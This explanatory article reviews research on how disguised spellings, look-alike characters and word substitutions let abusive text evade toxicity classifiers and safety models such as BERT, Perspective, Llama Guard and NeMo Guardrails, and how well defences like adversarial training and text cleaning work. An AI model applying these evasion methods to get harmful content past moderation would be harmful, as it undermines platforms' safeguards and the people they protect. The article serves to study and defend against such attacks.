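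On the Wikipedia comments, the main drawback is extra false alarms. BERT's recall falls only slightly, from 0.914 to 0.904, but its precision drops from 0.55 to 0.51, so it flags roughly 650 more harmless comments. The CDAE's recall rises slightly.

After this retraining, BERT's F1 on Wikipedia falls by 0.032 on ordinary comments and rises by 0.018 on disguised ones, which is a poor trade. The trade is good when measured by AUC, which falls by 0.006 on ordinary comments and rises by 0.039 on disguised ones. A platform that retrained its classifier this way and then set the threshold on a realistic mixture of comments might avoid much of the F1 loss. On the tweets, the trade is good by F1 as well.

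One of the paper's results for ordinary tweets is inconsistent. The paper gives BERT's recall after adversarial training as 0.739, a change of −11.4% from 0.721, but 0.739 would be an increase, and a fall of 11.4% would give 0.639. The reported F1 fits either value because F1 treats precision and recall alike. A recall of 0.739 implies a precision of about 0.64, and a recall of 0.639 implies a precision of about 0.74, so the paper may have swapped the two measures. After retraining, BERT caught a few more offensive tweets if its recall was 0.739, or about 20 fewer if it was 0.639.

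### Averaging BERT and the CDAE

Since the two models seemed to fail in different ways, Kurita and coauthors built an ensemble that averages the models' predicted probabilities. They reported that it outperformed both models under the combined attack.

Without adversarial training, it is doubtful that combining BERT and the CDAE improves on either model alone for the Wikipedia comments. The ensemble's recall rises to 0.725, far above either model's, but its precision, calculated from its recall and F1 of 0.590, falls to about 0.50, compared with 0.59 for BERT. It catches about 730 more toxic comments than BERT and raises about 1,900 more false alarms. Its F1 is the lowest of the three, and its AUC is only 0.003 above the CDAE's. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from flagging more comments.

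With adversarial training, the ensemble raises recall from BERT's 0.765 to 0.799 while precision stays at about 0.52, so it detects about 200 more toxic comments with only about 100 more false alarms. AUC rises by only 0.002.

The tweets provide better evidence for the ensemble. After adversarial training, it catches 145 offensive tweets with 89 false alarms, while the CDAE alone catches 143 with 140 false alarms. AUC rises from 0.769 to 0.827, and the choice of test tweets alone would not easily produce a change that large.

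Kurita and colleagues credit these gains to the models' complementary strengths. That is plausible, but averaging often helps even when the models are alike, because their random errors partly cancel. The paper doesn't compare the ensemble with one made of two separately trained BERTs, which would have shown how much the CDAE contributes. It also has no results for the ensemble on ordinary text. Kurita and colleagues call the ensemble "cheap", which is debatable because both models have to run on every comment.

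### How reliable are the comparisons?

Unlike BERT, the CDAE in these tests had trained on the same three kinds of letter change that the attack uses, and on 1.8 million online comments. Its better handling of altered letters could come from the denoising, from familiarity with how people write in comment sections, or from both. Training BERT further on the same comments would have helped to separate these explanations. The CDAE might also do less well against a different disguise, such as removing the spaces between words. It takes whole words as its units, and Gröndahl and colleagues had already found that removing spaces could defeat word-based detectors.

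Kurita and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained the large version of BERT hundreds of times on each of four tasks, changing only the random seed. With 67,000 training examples, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.003. With 2,500 to 8,600 examples, it was between 0.06 and 0.10, partly because some runs failed to learn the task at all. The smaller version of BERT can be much steadier. On one of the same small tasks, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found a standard deviation in test error of 2.24 percentage points for the large version and 0.80 for the smaller. The Wikipedia results on ordinary text are probably stable because the classifiers were trained on 159,000 comments, but the Twitter results, with 13,240 training tweets,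 could vary more by chance.

Chance differences between training runs may matter more when text is disguised. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on unfamiliar sentences that swapped subject and object. Training BERT on ordinary comments and testing it on disguised ones is similar, so a second run might have changed the ranking of BERT and the CDAE.

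The attacker in these experiments also never adapts to the defense. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) had used a harder test seven months earlier, also at Carnegie Mellon, but Kurita's paper does not cite it. In that test, the attacker tried every permitted one-letter edit to a movie review until the classifier changed its answer. Swapping two adjacent letters cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 64.1%, and adversarial training raised it only to 69.2%.

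Pruthi and colleagues had more success with a separate network, similar to the CDAE, that guesses the intended words from their letters and context before the text reaches BERT. It restored accuracy to 88.3% against swapped letters, 81.1% against deleted letters and 78.0% against added ones. They also found that recognizing more words correctly did not always make the classifier more robust. An attacker who can try many misspellings of a word also benefits when they produce many different outputs, because each output is another chance to fool the classifier. The CDAE outputs continuous vectors, which can differ with every misspelling, so it may be vulnerable to such an attacker in a way the 2019 tests could not reveal.

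## Have the findings held up?

Later studies test the 2019 paper's findings only indirectly, because they used other attacks and models and mostly other data. They support its warning that disguised abuse gets past classifiers. The evidence is weaker for its preferred remedy, a character-level model, and fairly good for ordinary retraining, which Kurita and colleagues trusted less.

### Do people disguise words the way the attack does?

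Kurita and colleagues wrote rules for altering letters and assumed that people alter words in similar ways. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) started from real posts instead. Their algorithm, ANTHRO, extracted over 600,000 altered spellings from more than 18 million sentences in sources such as Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit and news comments.

ANTHRO gives each word a code for its sound. In the main tests, the code keeps the word's first two letters, drops later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits. Consonants that sound alike get the same digit, and look-alike characters such as "0" and "o" count as the same letter. Two words count as variants if they share a code and differ by only a few letter edits, as with "dirty" and "dirrrty".

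Many of these spellings differ from those in the 2019 work. People repeat letters, insert hyphens, and capitalize part of a word to reveal another, as in "democRATs". The 2019 attack has no rules for these tricks. The text cleaning used in that work, which lowercased comments and shortened long runs of a letter, would have undone some of them anyway.

Le and colleagues also checked whether machine-made spellings occur in real comments. They used three rule-based attacks to disguise more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched 34 million news comments for the disguised spellings. Only 7.1% of the spellings from TextBugger, an attack known for imitating typing errors, appeared. For two attacks that rely on accented or look-alike characters, the share was below 0.3%. But on Reddit, where the test covered just five common swear words, at least 50 people had used 51.6% of TextBugger's spellings.

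The 2019 attack was not one of the three, but it has similar weaknesses. In a separate comparison, raters thought a person was more likely to have written spellings like "stuupid" than ones like "sutpid", which the 2019 scrambling rule can produce from "stupid".

Human-written spellings still fool classifiers. When an attacker could keep trying ANTHRO's human-written spellings until the classification changed, 72% of the toxic comments that BERT had caught got through, compared with 76% for TextBugger. For RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that distinguishes capital letters, the figures were 84% for ANTHRO and 77% for TextBugger. The paper's headline rates of 82.7% and 90.7% are for an attack that combined human and machine-made spellings. These rates are not comparable with the 2019 losses in recall because the 2019 attacker could not keep trying.

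Le and colleagues also tested disguised spellings written by people on 200 toxic comments, choosing the words to replace at random rather than by searching. The Perspective API's score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when a quarter of the words were disguised and to 0.82 when half were. They call this score precision, but it is presumably the share of comments that Perspective caught, since every comment was toxic. The loss is modest, perhaps because random selection leaves many insults intact.

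For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) took toxic sentences from Civil Comments, used a BERT classifier to find the word in each that most influenced the prediction, and replaced it with a disguised spelling from ANTHRO. Crowd workers then judged whether the results were plausible, and 1,339 of 2,120 sentences passed the checks.

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the original sentences and 67.2% of the disguised ones. BERT caught only 55.7% of the disguised ones. Its score on the originals is not in the text, but Perspective's was the lowest of the models tested, so BERT's score fell by at least 25.7 percentage points. It fell by a similar amount, about 31 points, on the Wikipedia comments in 2019, and in this test the researchers altered only one word per sentence. The test may have been harder for BERT than for Perspective because a BERT model chose the words.

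The two studies share authors and a source of disguised spellings, and in both, the researchers inserted those spellings into other people's comments. The studies show that real disguised spellings can get past a filter, but not how often real users get past one by using them.

### Do models that read letters resist better?

The 2019 paper attributed much of BERT's weakness to its fixed list of word pieces and proposed building word vectors from letters. Google and Jigsaw later took a similar approach with Perspective. *A New Generation of Perspective API* cites the 2019 paper as earlier character-level work on toxicity, but the new model's design comes from Charformer, a network several of the same Google researchers had published in 2021.

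Charformer reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. A plain English letter takes one byte and a Greek letter takes two. The network gives each byte a vector and then learns its own word pieces in four steps:

1. It combines neighboring vectors into blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, so each position in the text has four candidate pieces.
2. It scores the four candidates and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
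3. It adds the candidates together according to those weights.
4. It averages the results in pairs, which halves the length of the sequence that the rest of the network has to process.

The third step is

X̂ᵢ = Σ_b P_{b,i} X_{b,i}

where X_{b,i} is the candidate of b bytes at position i and P_{b,i} is its weight. Training adjusts the scoring along with the rest of the network, so the model can learn which groupings are useful.

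Perspective's developers tested classifiers on obfuscated text by replacing letters in Civil Comments with look-alikes at rates from 0% to 50%. At 30%, a five-letter word has a 17% chance of staying intact (0.7^5). The classifiers had no special training on such text. They performed about equally well on unaltered comments. All of them got worse as the rate rose, but the Charformer model did best at every rate above 0%.

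The developers then trained two of the models on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. The byte-level Charformer recovered fully, to an AUC of 86.0 out of 100. A subword model, mT5-small, reached 84.5, 2.1 points below its score on ordinary text. The byte-level design therefore helped, but the gap after retraining was only 1.5 points.

Some of that gap may come from the pretraining data rather than the use of bytes. The Charformer model was pretrained partly on a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, while mT5 was pretrained on general web text. But the first test also included a multilingual BERT pretrained on the same private collection, and it still did worse than Charformer on disguised text, which makes this explanation less likely. On ordinary English comments sent to Perspective, however, this BERT was slightly better, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.977.

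On December 9, 2021, Jigsaw launched a larger version of the new model for Arabic, Simplified Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Hindi and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English in Latin letters. English stayed on the older system, with the new model available only as an experimental option. The obfuscation test, which was in English, is therefore a poor guide to how well Perspective handled disguised English comments.

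Le and colleagues tried another alternative to word pieces, a small network that takes only the sound codes of words as input. ANTHRO's spellings fooled it on 14% of toxic comments, compared with 72% for BERT. This advantage disappeared against the combined attack, which could also use spellings that change a word's sound and fooled the network on 86% of toxic comments, compared with 82% for BERT. Adversarial training on human spellings from a separate set of comments lowered BERT's rate on the combined attack to 72%.

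### Are classifiers still easy to fool, and do the defenses still help?

Bespalov reported in 2023 that an attack called ToxicTrap succeeded more than 98% of the time against detectors that assign several toxicity labels at once. ToxicTrap changes a small share of the words in a comment and queries the detector to find which changes work.

Such success rates can be too high, because an altered comment may no longer be toxic. For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) generated about 937,000 altered comments with 25 attack methods, including versions of ToxicTrap. They then removed duplicates, unnatural text and comments that were no longer toxic, which left about 265,000. In samples that people checked, 88.5% of comments were still toxic before this filtering and 94.2% after.

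They then ran the filtered comments through four moderation systems that had played no part in creating them. Like the 2019 attack, this test needs no access to the target. They also collected harmless comments that small changes had caused a classifier to flag. These are the results for comments from Jigsaw data:

| System | Altered toxic comments missed | Altered harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
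| Detoxify | 36.2% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 3.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 8.9% | 60.3% |

NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest toxic comments, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. Llama Guard's miss rate probably overstates its vulnerability to obfuscation, because its makers designed it to detect categories of serious harm that don't include ordinary rudeness. Llama Guard's successor catches only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in Jigsaw data even when they are unaltered.

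Adversarial training still helped, with the same side effect as in 2019. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it cut the share of altered toxic comments missed from 75.0% to 14.6%, but raised the share of altered harmless comments flagged from 56.4% to 75.1%. When Zhu and colleagues balanced the training data with more altered harmless comments, the model missed 16.3% of the altered toxic comments and flagged 53.0% of the altered harmless ones. Its F1 on ordinary comments was also slightly higher than before any adversarial training. The same remedy could be useful for the models in the 2019 paper.

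#### Switching off attention heads

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked inside the models for the source of the weakness. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how the classifier's predictions changed. Their attack replaced words instead of altering letters. It also used the model's gradients, which required far more access to the model than the 2019 attack did.

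A single attention head seemed to account for much of the damage. On Jigsaw comments, switching off one head corrected 70.4% of the misclassifications that the attack had caused in RoBERTa and 50.5% of those in BERT. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, the figure was about 24% for both models.

The researchers then compared switching off two heads with two kinds of retraining. One adds small disturbances to the word vectors during training, and the other adds altered texts to the training data, as Kurita and colleagues did. The table gives accuracy on altered texts, with the change in accuracy on ordinary text in parentheses.

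| Classifier and dataset | Two heads off | Training on disturbed vectors | Training on altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0% (−0.2) | 42.7% (+0.1) | 65.8% (−6.1) |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1% (−0.6) | 69.0% (+0.4) | 59.1% (−10.9) |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1% (−1.0) | 35.0% (+0.8) | 45.3% (+0.5) |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8% (−0.7) | 38.7% (+0.7) | 58.9% (+0.2) |

Without a defense, accuracy on the altered texts is close to zero because the researchers kept only the texts on which the attack had succeeded. The attack succeeded 67.9% of the time against BERT on Jigsaw comments.

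The Jigsaw results provide little evidence about disguised abuse, although they appear to favor switching off heads. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments attacked were toxic. The attack fooled BERT on 5,026 comments, so at least 88% of those were harmless comments that BERT wrongly flagged. A program that never flagged anything would get all of these harmless comments right, and would also score 92% on the original comments.

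These heads mainly detect toxicity, so switching them off makes a classifier flag fewer comments. This reduces accuracy only slightly when few comments are toxic, but on a test set that was 90% toxic, it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary text by 36.9 points. A platform worried about missing insults could easily miss more of them by doing this.

RoBERTa's results on ToxiGen are easier to interpret because about 45% of the altered texts in that dataset were toxic. Training on altered texts worked about twice as well as switching off attention heads and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. This supports the simplest of the 2019 defenses, though against a different kind of attack.

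Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tested Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter language model built for moderation. The attack succeeded on 80.5% of ToxiGen texts, and switching off one of the model's 1,024 heads restored 37.3% of the correct verdicts. They did not measure how this affected performance on ordinary text. Altered texts made for BERT and RoBERTa succeeded against Llama Guard 2 at most 15% of the time overall, but 31–42% of the time when the text was toxic, so an attacker could sometimes evade the model without access to it.

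#### Disguised text in Korean and Polish

Most of this research is on English, and other writing systems allow other disguises. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, studied altered Korean text on travel and map websites and derived five kinds of rules, which change a word's sound, its appearance, its script, or the order and spacing of its syllables, or add symbols and emojis. Adding symbols and emojis is the closest any of these later tests comes to the 2019 distractors. The researchers applied two to four kinds of change to each of 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences.

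When trained on ordinary sentences, XLM-R, a multilingual subword model, reached an F1 of 95.1 out of 100 on ordinary sentences but only 53.7 on disguised ones. After training on disguised sentences, it scored 96.3 on ordinary sentences and 89.6 on disguised ones. Two other classifiers also improved on disguised text, by 6 and 15 points, and neither got worse on ordinary text. A fixed list of word pieces is evidently less of an obstacle than the 2019 paper suggested, at least when the developer knows the disguises. The same rules produced the disguised sentences for training and testing, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would handle new disguises.

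A Polish system combines training on disguised text with a step that cleans up the input. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a safety classifier from the software company Billennium. Before classification, rules replace look-alike Cyrillic and Greek letters, close gaps inside words, shorten repeated letters and turn digits back into letters. Unlike the 2018 filter for Perspective, these rules need no list of offensive words.

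The researchers disguised 520 prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's predictions changed.

| Disguise | Changed without cleaning | Changed with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Spaces inside words | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Heavy combination | 12.4% | 7.8% |
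| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The classifier was trained on the first three disguises and handled them better than inserted spaces or repeated letters. This fits the worry that adversarial training protects best against the disguises a developer anticipated. Cleaning the text closed most of the gap, but Górski and colleagues acknowledge that it has the same limitation, because their rules reverse changes they made themselves. The prompts are also mostly requests for help with crimes, so the percentages may not apply to insults in a comment section.

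Disguises written by people are harder to undo. On the *NoisyHate* sentences, spelling suggestions from Google Search restored 75.5% of the altered words. A simple checker that considers one word at a time restored 72.8%, and NeuSpell, a neural corrector that uses the whole sentence, restored only 58.3%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the simple checker did well because it always returns a guess. The result is some evidence against the 2019 paper's argument that context is important for recovering disguised words, although NeuSpell had not been trained on disguises like these.

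Large language models could in principle recognize disguised insults without special training. In the Korean study, however, much smaller classifiers trained on disguised text could match or beat GPT-4.1 prompted with five examples. GPT-4.1 was the best of four language models at restoring disguised neutral sentences to their original form. GPT-4.1 and the GPT-3.5 system in *TaeBench* are far behind the models of late 2026, so these results are probably a poor guide to what a current model would miss.

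### The closure of the Perspective API

Researchers have tested many of these disguises on Jigsaw's Perspective API, which will soon shut down. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day. It says demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced, and it offers users no direct help in moving to another service.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They argue that Perspective's closure makes an existing problem permanent. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers, so scores from different years were never strictly comparable. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

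Retraining sometimes made Perspective better at detecting disguised toxic comments. In 2022, Ye and colleagues rescored four examples from earlier attack papers. The attacks had originally lowered their toxicity scores to between 0.07 and 0.27, but the newer version of Perspective scored them between 0.55 and 0.88. Without version records, outsiders cannot tell which change to the model raised the scores.

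To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts. It is much less useful for studying deliberate obfuscation, because it has no scores for newly altered comments, and nobody will be able to request them after December 31.
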